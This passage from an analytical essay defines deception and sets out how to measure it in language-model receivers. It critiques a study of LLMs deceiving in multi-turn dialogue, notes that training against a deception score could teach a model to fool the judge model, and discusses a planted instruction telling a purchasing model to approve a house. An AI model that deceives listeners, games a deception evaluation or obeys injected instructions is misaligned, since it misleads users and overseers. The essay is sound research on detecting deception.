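The sender's reason also depends on which alternative we choose. Sahbane and colleagues define intention relative to another policy, which in the war game is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Suppose we compare always defending with always retreating instead. If the target were certain to hold off, the signaller would expect 2.9 from always defending and 2.1 from always retreating, since it is strong nine times in ten. It would still prefer to defend, so by this comparison it does not count as intending to prevent an attack.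 We can avoid this result by considering only the occasions when the signaller is weak, because it would then prefer retreating, worth 3, to defending, worth 2.

Sahbane and colleagues also use their test during training, to stop an agent from learning deceptive policies. The algorithm starts with a reference policy known to be safe. Whenever it finds a better policy that passes the test, that policy becomes the new reference, so the baseline changes as the agent learns.

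### Telling part of the truth

Suppose a car is faulty, and a buyer asks the seller about repairs. The table shows the buyer's credence that the car is faulty before the seller responds and after each possible response.

| Situation | Credence in "faulty" |
|---|---|
| Before the seller responds | 0.20 |
| The seller says nothing | 0.30 |
| The seller says "It has had some work done" | 0.40 |
| The seller says "The gearbox slips" | 0.95 |

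The seller says that the car has had some work done. The buyer is now closer to the truth than before, and closer than if the seller had said nothing, but much further from it than if the seller had told them about the gearbox. The remark is therefore deceptive under Sobel's definition but not under the earlier-state baseline. Sobel describes partial disclosure as the only economically relevant situation in which the two approaches differ.

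To apply the causal definition, we need to know why the seller made the remark. If the buyer will buy whenever their credence that the car is sound is above 0.5, they believe it is sound both before and after the remark. The seller has deceived them if he chose vague words because an admission would have lost the sale. He has not deceived them if he would have said the same to someone who was certain to buy, perhaps because he says it about every car.

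Sobel has two objections to using the earlier state. A message can count as deceptive even if the receiver's beliefs would have been the same after any other message, and sometimes every message the sender could send counts as deceptive. Both apply to a suspicious buyer whose credence that a roof is sound falls from 0.7 to 0.5 after any conversation with a seller. If the roof is sound, anything the seller says, including the truth, leaves the buyer's credence less accurate than before.

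Sobel notes that the second problem can't arise in equilibrium. When a receiver updates by Bayes' rule and knows the sender's strategy, its credences after each possible message average out to its earlier credence, so at least one message doesn't lower its credence in the truth. This isn't guaranteed for incoherent receivers, so the earlier state is a worse baseline for them than for Sobel's receivers.

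But Sobel's own baseline is demanding. By that standard, a seller who volunteers three faults and keeps quiet about a fourth has deceived the buyer if he could have mentioned all four and been believed. It seems better to let the baseline depend on the accusation. If the seller is accused of saying something misleading, the natural comparison is with silence or a neutral remark. If he is accused of hiding something he should have disclosed, the comparison is with disclosure.

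The receiver's earlier state is still evidence of whether it already had the belief. Its already having the belief doesn't always excuse the sender, because some philosophers also count maintaining a false belief as deception.

### Receivers whose answers vary

Whichever baseline we choose, we have to compare two measurements of the receiver, and an unstable receiver's answers can change even without a message. If a language model assigns "the roof is sound" a probability of 0.50 on one run and 0.65 on the next, a message sent between the runs will seem to have persuaded it, even if the message had no effect.

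Differences in the questions can have the same effect. A buyer may give a lower credence in "sound" after a question about damp than after one about the view. If the interviewer asks about damp only in the second interview, the seller may appear to have caused the drop.

Asking a receiver what it believes can also create the belief, just as offering a bet can. Asking both before and after the message makes this worse, because a buyer who has already answered 0.6 may repeat it to stay consistent, or may listen to the seller with the question in mind. It is safer to ask only afterwards and to get the baseline from separate runs in which the receiver heard something else.

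Liu, Zheng and colleagues used a matched design of this kind in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot study of how unsupported premises build up over a conversation. They ran each of nine synthetic personas under three policies: periodic grounding, a one-time safety framing, and no intervention. Matching removes differences between personas from the comparison of policies. But each persona had only one conversation under each policy, 27 in total, so a difference for any single persona could be ordinary variation.

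### A procedure for unstable receivers

The following procedure combines matching with repetition.

1. Write down the claim, the sender's message and the alternative that the accusation calls for.
2. Prepare one version of the conversation with the message, one with the alternative, and one with no message, where a neutral remark of about the same length takes its place.
3. Word the question in at least two ways, one about the claim and one about its denial. Use the same wordings in the same order in every version.
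4. Run each combination many times from a fresh start, and ask only at the end.
5. For each wording, calculate the difference between the version with the message and the chosen baseline.
6. Conclude that the message contributed to the false belief only if the difference exceeds a margin fixed in advance on every wording.

The margin should be larger than ordinary variation. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, and there are 50 runs of each combination. The standard error of a difference between two averages is then

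0.15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.03,

and a margin of two standard errors is 0.06. As a check, one can split the runs with no message into two halves and see how far their averages differ. The table shows possible results for a house whose roof leaks.

| Question | No message | After "The roof is sound" | After "The roof leaks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How likely is it that the roof is sound?" | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
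| "How likely is it that the roof leaks?" (1 minus the answer) | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The seller's claim raised the credence in "sound" by 0.15 on one wording and 0.13 on the other compared with no message, both well above the margin. Someone who used the "leaks" wording in the runs with no message and the "sound" wording after the seller's claim would have found a rise of only 0.05 and dismissed it. With the wordings swapped, they would have found a rise of 0.23.

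Comparing with the neutral version also helps control for beliefs that the question creates, since these appear in every version and cancel out unless the question and the message reinforce each other. To check for this, one can have the receiver make a decision in some runs without asking it anything. For the behavioural and acceptance readings, one compares the receiver's choices between versions instead of its reported credences.

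If a receiver's behaviour varies between runs, the procedure shows that a message made a false belief more common, but not whether it caused the belief on a particular occasion. Suppose a receiver relies on the false claim in 60 runs out of 100 without the message and in 90 out of 100 with it. If the message never stops the receiver from relying on the claim, 30 of those 90 beliefs, or one third, are due to the message. The share can't exceed 40 out of 90, or 44 per cent, because the receiver lacks the belief in only 40 runs without the message. So on any one occasion when the receiver holds the belief after getting the message, it would more likely than not have held it anyway. A court therefore couldn't find that the sender probably caused the belief on that occasion, but a regulator would still have good reason to prohibit the message.

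### Measuring false beliefs in dialogue

Abdulhai and colleagues, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured how conversations between language models changed the listener's beliefs. (A version listed under the title *Deception in Dialogue* gives the same headline figures.) They used four tasks:

- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The facts at issue are whether the house is big and whether it has a garage, a quiet neighbourhood, a basement and a backyard.
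- A nutritionist advises a patient on five possible ways to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate some or all of a $2 bonus, and can distort five facts about the charity.
- Two agents divide books, hats and balls between them. Each knows only how much the items are worth to itself, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, produced over 24,000 dialogues. The listener was also a language model and had no instructions to suspect its partner.

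The researchers then compared five measures of deception. For three of them, a judge model assessed each of the speaker's utterances, deciding whether it was deceptive, how deceptive it was from 1 to 5, or whether it was false. A fourth, "deceptive regret", is the average amount by which the listener's beliefs change after each utterance, whether towards the truth or away from it. The fifth is the new measure, belief misalignment:

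score = (total error after the last utterance − total error before the first) / number of utterances.

The total error is the sum, over all features, of the distance between the listener's belief and the truth, which is 1 or 0 for each feature. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth than it was at baseline, before the speaker said anything.

To see which measure best matched human judgement, 20 annotators rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive).

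| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of utterances judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of utterances judged false | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness rating | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment did best, but its lead over deceptive regret is too small to rely on. If we treat the 60 dialogues as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret did surprisingly well, given that it does not measure whether the listener's new beliefs are true.

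The widely quoted finding that models deceive in about 26 per cent of dialogue turns seems to be based on the judge model's labels rather than on the listener's beliefs. The figure matches the share of utterances that the judge model called deceptive, averaged across the four tasks.

### Working the formula

Suppose a listener begins with a credence of 0.5 in each of the house's five features, for a total error of 2.5. The seller then makes four remarks. The table gives the listener's credences afterwards in each feature and in its denial.

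| Feature | Truth | Credence in the feature | Error | Credence in the denial | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Garage | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quiet neighbourhood | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Basement | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Backyard | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.3 | | 2.4 |

The score based on the credences in the features is (3.3 − 2.5)/4 = 0.2, so the seller appears to have misled the listener. If the researcher had asked about the negated features instead, the score would have been (2.4 − 2.5)/4 = −0.025, and the seller would appear to have informed the listener very slightly. The two scores would always be equal for a coherent listener, because a listener with a credence of 0.8 in "big" would have a credence of 0.2 in "not big", and both are 0.8 from the truth. They can differ here because this listener's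 credences in "big" and "not big" add up to 1.2.

Two other features of the formula matter even when the listener is coherent. It adds up errors, so a seller who corrects one false belief and creates another can score zero. To decide whether the seller deceived the buyer about the neighbourhood, one has to look at the buyer's error on that point separately. The formula also divides by the number of utterances. If the seller had needed eight remarks instead of four to raise the error from 2.5 to 3.3, the score would have been 0.1, though the buyer would have been just as misled.

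### Whose beliefs the score measures

Abdulhai and colleagues used a separate model to estimate the beliefs in the formula, rather than reading them from the listener itself. This model received the dialogue so far and the listener's private information, and estimated what the listener believed. In the published examples, the estimate for each feature is either 1 or 0, so changing one estimate in a four-utterance dialogue can move the score by 0.25.

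If the guessing model makes the same mistake before and after the conversation, the mistake cancels out, but if it makes a new one at the end, the formula attributes it to the speaker. This may have happened in one published example, in which a charity worker persuades a donor to give $1.50 without mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children and has no passionate team. Abdulhai and colleagues say that these omissions led the donor to believe that the charity had already helped 100 children. But according to their estimates, the donor already believed this, and also that the charity had a passionate team, before the worker's first reply.

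The dialogue's score of 0.25 comes from two other beliefs, which changed only in the last estimate. According to that estimate, the donor came to believe that the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never mentioned, and stopped believing that its next project is a community kitchen, although the two had discussed the kitchen throughout. These changes look more like errors by the guessing model than effects of what the worker said.

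We can still reasonably call the charity worker deceptive, because the worker could have corrected the donor's false beliefs and didn't, which Sobel's definition counts as deception. But this judgement compares the conversation with a more honest one, whereas the formula compares the donor after the conversation with the donor before it.

In another example, a patient says that exercise has its benefits but that they would rather not do any. The guessing model's final estimate is that the patient does not believe exercise boosts energy. That estimate may reflect the patient's preference rather than a belief, and this one feature accounts for half of the dialogue's positive score.

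Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure could overstate deception if a listener reads too much into minor cues, or understate it if the listener is stubborn. They say their setup avoids these problems because the listener is rational. That describes their idealized listener, which assumes the speaker's statements are probably true, but a language model playing a buyer may not behave that way.

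The correlation with human ratings doesn't show that the guesses are right either. The annotators rated how deceptive each dialogue was, so the correlation supports using the score to predict how deceptive a conversation looks to an observer. One could test whether the guesses match the listener's beliefs by asking the listener the repeated and matched questions described above, in copies of the conversation, and checking its answers against what it does.

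Another reason for caution is that four of the eight models in the house task scored lower when told to lie than when given no such instruction. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 without an instruction, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may add too many caveats. It is also possible that the score partly measures something other than deception.

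### What the 77.6 per cent reduction means

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6 per cent lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The researchers do not regard this as a significant sacrifice, although it is a fall of about a quarter.

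The 77.6 per cent figure is hard to interpret because these scores are normalised to run from 0 to 1. In the house task, the original scores ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the normalisation is linear, a conversation that leaves the listener's total error unchanged scores 0.67, not 0. The score of 0.49 then corresponds to about −0.27 on the original scale, and 0.11 to about −0.84. On that assumption, both models on average left the listener with fewer false beliefs than it started with, and the trained model removed more of them. That would be an improvement, but it would not mean that the model had stopped deceiving in that percentage of cases.

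The training and the test also used the same measure. A model could lower its score either by making the listener's beliefs more accurate or by learning to write dialogues from which the guessing model infers accurate beliefs. Human ratings of dialogues from before and after training would help distinguish these two possibilities.

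## Judging a language-model receiver from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a language model to buy houses, and a seller tells it something misleading about a roof. It sounds natural to say that the seller has deceived the model. But the same model may be taking part in thousands of other conversations at the time, and the seller's remark reaches only one of them. So before testing what the receiver believes, one has to decide what the receiver is. (Numerical examples without a source are illustrations, as before.)

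### The model, the conversation or the character

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and every conversation runs the same weights on different text. A seller's remark in a conversation doesn't change the weights, so it can't deceive the trained model into a false belief about the roof. Someone who slipped false claims into the training text might be able to, because training does change the weights.

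Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons. The trained model stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations for one set of beliefs to fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive turns of one conversation may run in different data centres, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once.

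Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar answer from interpretationism, the kind of view Dennett holds. They think nobody can predict a model's behaviour across all its conversations from one set of beliefs and desires, but that such predictions are often accurate within a single conversation.

These views differ when a service switches models partway through a conversation. Chalmers holds that the same individual continues, while Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two minds, one after the other. They base this on how models process text. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them to process later words. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model can't use these stored results.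 It has to reread the transcript and compute its own, which may lead to a different rhyme.

If one model reads the seller's remark and another makes the purchase, the second has also read the remark, as part of the transcript. We can judge whether the second model was deceived by testing it on that transcript, without deciding whether it is the same individual as the first.

Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even from one step of processing to the next, because he thinks little besides the transcript connects the steps. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the results stored from earlier steps carry far more information than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and processes the next, it draws on 64,000 links to the earlier ones. This is good evidence that a lot of information passes forward, but it doesn't prove that the information belongs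 to a single believer.

Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as candidates. They use "persona" to mean a stable, recognisable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train most models to be. On one of their views, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. On another, all activity by the same persona in the same model belongs to one mind, even across conversations.

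Beckmann and Butlin report some evidence that personas affect what a model treats as true. They cite research in which an internal signal separating claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false depended on the persona. They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They altered only the stored results from the model's own earlier turns, moving them about 15 per cent towards the assistant persona, and asked "Who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a language model every time with it. They describe this result as preliminary.

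Ordinary role-play seems to have a shallower effect. In another study they cite, models convincingly played historical figures while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. So telling a purchasing model to act as a cautious buyer probably doesn't create a new believer.

The conversation is usually the right receiver, because it contains both the message and the decision. If the persona changes between the two, one should test the model before and after the change. Some systems also write notes for use in later conversations. If the purchasing model records "roof: sound" in a shared file, and the insurance and building work are arranged from that file in other conversations, the whole system is a better choice of receiver, much like the purchasing office with its rulebook.

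### How far conversations differ

The choice of conversation would matter little in practice if every conversation with the same model reached the same opinion. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains and had each model reason about each case five times, without asking it for a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

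About half the variation among answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. When a model had happened to reason towards kidney disease, it tended to give a high probability each time it continued from that text. Continuing from a different piece of reasoning about the same patient could lead to consistently lower probabilities.

In a second experiment, they produced 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one. As in their main analysis, they predicted decisions from stated probabilities and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the decisions and probabilities followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, so a model's opinions tend to be partly shared across conversations and partly formed within each one. The results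 cover only two models, and the proportions could differ for others.

This affects how many runs one needs. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, and we collect 50 of them by taking 5 pieces of reasoning and asking 10 times after each. If half the variance comes from the reasoning, these are worth only about

50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 9

independent answers. The standard error of the average is then 0.05, when a calculation that treated all 50 as independent would give 0.02. To find out what a message generally does to a model, it is better to let the model reason afresh in every run. To find out what one particular conversation led it to believe, one should copy that conversation, including the reasoning, and ask the questions in the copies.

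### What would count as a belief

Once we know where to look for a belief, we still need to know what would count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for something inside the model that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses when generating text.

The first standard is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein intend this only as a starting point, so it still allows the model to have some false beliefs. Someone learning to interpret a foreign speaker begins with whether it is raining, and only later tries to work out where the speaker is mistaken. In the same way, we should check that a purchasing model gets clear cases right before we conclude that it is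 wrong about this roof.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a representation tracks truth, because it might track another property that coincides with truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a claim or whether the claim is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that seemed to detect truth with over 80 per cent accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

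Coherence requires the representation to be roughly consistent, to cover combinations of claims, and to give the same result when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. If it works for the locations of cities but not for the sizes of numbers, we can't rely on it for roofs. There is some weak evidence against uniformity, since the best direction for separating true statements from false ones differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

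The last standard, use, requires the representation to influence the model's behavior as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that recommends an umbrella for keeping dry in the rain. If researchers alter the representation so that the model treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

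All four standards come in degrees, so an incoherent receiver can still qualify as having beliefs to some extent. Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum, and they leave open how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation, which is the question that matters most for deception. Their standards can help establish that the purchasing model has beliefs, but finding the effect of the seller's remark still requires a baseline.

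They doubt that one could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, partly because models did little besides produce text. A model that buys houses and sets budgets gives us more behaviour to examine. We can look for accuracy and use in its choices, as the behavioural procedure does by checking that the model buys after proof that a roof is sound and refuses after proof that it leaks. However, this doesn't test for a single internal representation, and a model could pass by tracking the truth in several different ways.

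Some people think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model at all. Murray Shanahan is wary of the word "belief" for simple chatbots, which he says can't "participate fully in the human language game of truth". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of a question about whether a pot is full of water. A person can go and look, but a simple chatbot can only produce a reply. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests treating such a system as playing the part of something with beliefs.

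Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a model can't know anything because it only predicts text. They say this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. These arguments make it reasonable to look for beliefs in language models, but they don't establish that a particular model has a belief about a roof.

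Shanahan also thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate for models that can check the world by taking in images, retrieving web pages or running code. On this view, it is more appropriate to say that a purchasing model has beliefs if it can order an inspection and respond to the result than if it only reads the seller's description. A sceptic can still accept that treating the model as a believer predicts its choices, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, but deny that it believes anything. For that sceptic, the verdicts below are about quasi-deception, although any financial loss to the company would be the same.

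### Informing a model and instructing it

A model may act as if it believes a claim because it is following an instruction in some text. Suppose the purchasing model reads a document with an instruction to approve the house without an inspection, and it complies. It would have done the same if it believed the roof was sound, but the instruction may not have changed its opinion of the roof.

Smolin and Wilder's experiments show how instructions can change a choice without changing a belief. Some of their prompts told a model to say yes whenever the probability of an event was at least some threshold, τ. In one version of their analysis, the chance of a yes is given by

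logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where z is again the model's hidden degree of belief. Take a patient for whom z is 0.15, and suppose α is 0 and β is 4. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the model recommends screening 86 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 20 per cent, it does so 20 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the recommendations might think that the model had changed its mind about the patient.

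The three-step behavioural procedure doesn't always catch this. If the instruction overrides everything else, the model approves even with proof that the roof leaks, and the score is undefined. But a weaker instruction may sway the model only when it is unsure. The model would then approve after the instruction, approve with proof that the roof is sound and refuse with proof that it leaks, as a believer would.

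One can tell the two apart by looking at a second decision that depends on the same claim but that the instruction doesn't cover. If the text only told the model to approve the purchase, it should have little effect on how much money the model sets aside for roof repairs. If the text convinced the model that the roof was sound, the model should set aside less. One has to compare this amount with what the model sets aside when it has read neither text, since it might set aside very little anyway.

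The second decision is more useful if a model that holds the belief would say no. An instruction can make a model more inclined to approve things in general, and it would then approve a second request too. A request to set money aside is a better test because a model that believes the roof is sound will decline it, while one that has only become more agreeable will not.

Some instructions cover every decision, for example by telling the model to treat the roof as sound for all purposes. The model may then use the claim as a premise everywhere, like a lawyer who plans a whole case around a client's innocence. One can ask the model for a plain estimate of whether the roof leaks, or withdraw the instruction and repeat the decisions. If the model stops relying on the claim once the instruction is withdrawn, it was probably following the instruction. Neither check is perfect. For example, the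 instruction may also cover the request for an estimate.

A text can also give an instruction and change a belief at the same time. If a surveyor tells a buyer to skip the inspection, the buyer will infer that the roof is fine. A model that only follows instructions may still have a false belief about who wrote them. If it approves the house because it thinks the model's owner wrote the instruction, when the seller did, the seller has deceived it about the author and not about the roof. One could test for this by giving the model the same text with the true author marked.

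Freedman and Toni's results suggest that asking the model why it approved is a poor substitute for these tests. Models named the attribute that their analysis identified between 37 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, its settings and the subject. But they hardly ever named an attribute that had nothing to do with the choice, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

### A true remark about a leaking roof

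The seller tells the purchasing model that the roof was "re-tiled last year". This is true, but the roof leaks, and he knows it. He mentions the tiles to get the model to buy without an inspection, and he wouldn't have mentioned them if it were already going to do so. Since his statement is true, the claim to test is "the roof is sound", which he hopes the model will infer.

He is accused of saying something misleading, so the baseline is the same conversation with a neutral remark in place of the one about the tiles. The researcher runs each version 200 times, with fresh reasoning each time, and uses five different wordings to ask how likely the roof is to be sound. The table gives the average answers, and the last column shows how much the remark multiplied the model's odds that the roof is sound.

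| Wording | Neutral remark | "Re-tiled last year" | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | × 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.62 | × 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | × 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.74 | × 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.80 | × 2.9 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.68 | |

The researcher also asks how likely the roof is to leak. The average answer falls only from 0.55 to 0.50. The model's two credences therefore total 1.04 after the neutral remark and 1.18 after the one about the tiles.

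Finally, the researcher records two decisions, with and without verified evidence about the roof.

| Decision | Neutral remark | "Re-tiled last year" | Remark and proof that the roof is sound | Remark and proof that it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys without an inspection | 40% | 85% | 92% | 8% |
| Reserves money for repairs | 75% | 60% | 10% | 95% |

The remark about the tiles has done more than make the model more willing to approve things. The model also reserves money less often after the remark, and it rates the roof as more likely to be sound on every wording. If the remark had only encouraged buying, we would expect purchases to rise and the other responses to stay the same.

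Repairing the model's credences by rescaling them to total 1 puts "sound" at 0.49/1.04, or 0.47, after the neutral remark and at 0.68/1.18, or 0.58, after the one about the tiles. The other two repairs give 0.47 and 0.59. The posterior therefore moves away from the truth under all three repairs, and with only two states that is enough for the remark to be deceptive under Sobel's definition. The naive reference listener would miss this, because it would learn only that the tiles were new.

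The size of the effect depends heavily on the question. The average credence in "sound" rose by 0.19, but the average credence in "leaks" fell by only 0.05. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, the two-standard-error margin is 0.03 with 200 runs of each version, which is smaller than the drop of 0.05. With 50 runs of each, the margin would have been 0.06, and the researcher could not have concluded from the "leaks" questions that the remark had any effect.

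On the behavioural reading, the purchase score is

(0.85 − 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.08) = 0.92.

The same calculation for the neutral remark gives 0.38. After hearing about the tiles, the model buys almost as often as it does with proof that the roof is sound. If the researcher had set the cut-off for belief at 0.8 beforehand, the model would count as believing that the roof is sound, and the seller would have deceived it. The remark also probably caused any given purchase. Without it, the model would have bought in about 40 runs out of 100, so the remark accounts for at least 45 of the 85 purchases, or 53 per cent.

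On the imprecise-credence reading, the five wordings stand for five members of a set. Every member is further from the truth after the remark about the tiles than after the neutral one, so the remark is deceptive under the every-member rule. But if a false belief requires every member to give the claim at least 0.85, the model doesn't have one, because its highest answer is 0.80.

Both of these answers are open to reasonable doubt. The wordings keep the same order and all move in the same direction, which fits a set of credences. But if the members of the set agreed about how strongly new tiles suggest a sound roof, the remark would multiply all their odds by the same factor, and here the factor ranges from 1.8 to 2.9. The members may disagree about this too, or the five questions may be uneven measurements of a single credence. Either way, the remark moved the model away from the truth.

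The threshold of 0.85 is a matter of choice. Dies and colleagues avoid picking a number in advance by using the lowest probability of truth among the claims that their probe classifies as true. This can be as low as about a third, because the probe has three categories. A similar threshold here would be the lowest credence at which the model, when summarizing a house for its owner, states without qualification that the roof is sound. If that were 0.65, only three of the five wordings would reach it, so the model still wouldn't have the false belief on every wording.

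The acceptance reading asks whether the model relies on the roof being sound in other decisions. For the repair money, acting as though the roof is sound means not reserving any. The score is

(0.60 − 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.95) = 0.41,

compared with 0.92 for the purchase. The model doesn't use "the roof is sound" as a premise throughout, so on this reading it does not believe the claim in general. At most, it accepts the claim for the purpose of buying, and one would have to look at more decisions about purchases to establish even that.

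If the model makes both decisions in every run, we can't fully explain the results by saying that the remark convinced it in some runs and had no effect in others. The model buys without an inspection in 85 runs out of 100 and reserves repair money in 60, so it does both in at least 45. In those runs, it skips the inspection as though the roof were sound but still sets aside money in case it leaks.

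That combination can be rational. A buyer who thinks there is a 42 per cent chance of a leak, as the rescaled credences suggest, may consider the house worth buying and still want some money in reserve, especially if keeping a reserve costs little. To see how much of the low score is due to caution, the researcher could make the reserve more expensive, until keeping one when the roof is sound would be about as bad as having none when it leaks. If the model then stopped reserving money, it would be relying on the roof being sound in both decisions. If it kept reserving money nearly as often, the low cost of a reserve would no longer explain the difference.

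## Choosing a reading when the verdicts differ

The seller deceived the purchasing model on some readings but not others, and the same is true of most receivers in earlier sections. The table gives the verdicts on whether the sender deceived each receiver about the quoted claim, which is false in every row. We assume the sender meets the conditions on intention and belief, so any difference between verdicts comes from how we read the receiver.

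| Receiver and claim | Substituted posterior | Behavioural | Imprecise-credence | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-game target, original stakes: "the signaller is strong" | Deceived | Deceived | Deceived | Deceived |
| War-game target, higher stakes: "the signaller is strong" | Deceived | Not deceived | Deceived | Deceived |
| Buyer in example B: "the roof is sound" | Repairs disagree | No choices to test | No usable set | No choices to test |
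| Coin receiver, told "agree" after heads: "the coin landed tails" | Not deceived | Not deceived | Depends on the rule | Not deceived |
| Engineer: "this cable is weak" | Not deceived | Deceived | Not deceived | Not deceived |
| House buyer with contradictory documents: "the roof is sound" | Deceived for building work | Depends on the decision | Depends on the rule | Deceived for building work |
| Model obeying an instruction to approve: "the roof is sound" | Not deceived | Deceived | Not deceived | Not deceived |
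| Purchasing model, told about new tiles: "the roof is sound" | Deceived | Deceived | Depends on the rule | Not deceived in general |

At the higher stakes, the target attacks as though the signaller were weak. But its credence in "strong" is still 0.9, and it would rely on that claim when the stakes are more ordinary.

The behavioural reading is based on a single choice, so both the engineer and the obedient model count as deceived under it. The engineer's supplier truthfully gave him the one-in-ten figure, and he assumes a weak cable only when he sets the load. The obedient model approves the house without changing its opinion of the roof.

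The coin receiver doesn't bet on tails or use it as a premise, and a reference listener that gives X even odds stays at 0.5. "Agree" is deceptive only under the some-member rule, provided the sender cannot say "heads".

The seller's letter worsens the credence that the buyer with contradictory documents uses for building work, but does not change the one she uses for insurance. If we treat the two credences as members of a set, the letter satisfies the some-member rule but not the every-member rule.

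The purchasing model's answers moved away from the truth on every wording, but none reached the threshold of 0.85, and the model often kept reserving money for repairs.

None of the four columns works for Example B. The buyer's credences don't even define a set of probabilities, because they can't be read as the same kind of limit after both messages. They total 1.5 after one message, so they could be upper limits but not lower ones, and 0.6 after the other, so they could be lower limits but not upper ones.

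The behavioural reading differs from all the others in three rows, where high stakes, caution or an order determines the receiver's choice, rather than the receiver's opinion of the claim. It misses a deception in one of these rows and finds one where there is none in the other two. In this table, the acceptance reading finds deception only where the substituted posterior does too, but other examples could break this pattern. If a seller exploited a buyer's faith in inspections, a posterior taken from a naive listener would miss the deception, while the acceptance reading could detect it.

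### Which mistake costs more

We could try to avoid choosing a reading by combining all four. Suppose each reading gives a false verdict of deception in 5 per cent of honest cases and misses 20 per cent of real deceptions, and that the errors are independent. If we accuse the sender whenever any reading gives a verdict of deception, we accuse falsely in 19 per cent of honest cases and miss almost no real deceptions. If we require all four to agree, we make almost no false accusations but miss 59 per cent of real deceptions. In practice the errors would overlap, because the readings draw on the same receiver, so the two rules would differ less. We would still have to choose which kind of mistake to risk more, and that depends on what the verdict is for.

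If a sender will lose money, reputation or liberty because of the verdict, a false charge is worse than a missed deception. The acceptance reading suits this purpose because it distinguishes a cautious engineer or an obedient model from a deceived one. The accuser should also show that the message caused the belief, and should have separate evidence of what the sender intended. Some deceivers will escape the charge under these requirements. That is easier to tolerate if we can still blame them for trying, since an attempt to deceive doesn't depend on what the receiver ended up believing.

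In a test that decides whether a company may release a system, missing a deception is usually worse than reporting one falsely, because users will encounter the missed deception after the release, whereas a false report means the company has to recheck some transcripts. Provided the stakes are balanced, the behavioural reading is a reasonable first filter, followed by the acceptance test for the conversations it flags.

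Comparing two systems is harder, because an error that affects one more than the other can reverse the ranking. Imagine 1,000 conversations with each system, 50 of them deceptive. A reading that catches 90 per cent of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones will flag 140 of the first system's conversations. Someone who knows those two error rates can recover the true rate:

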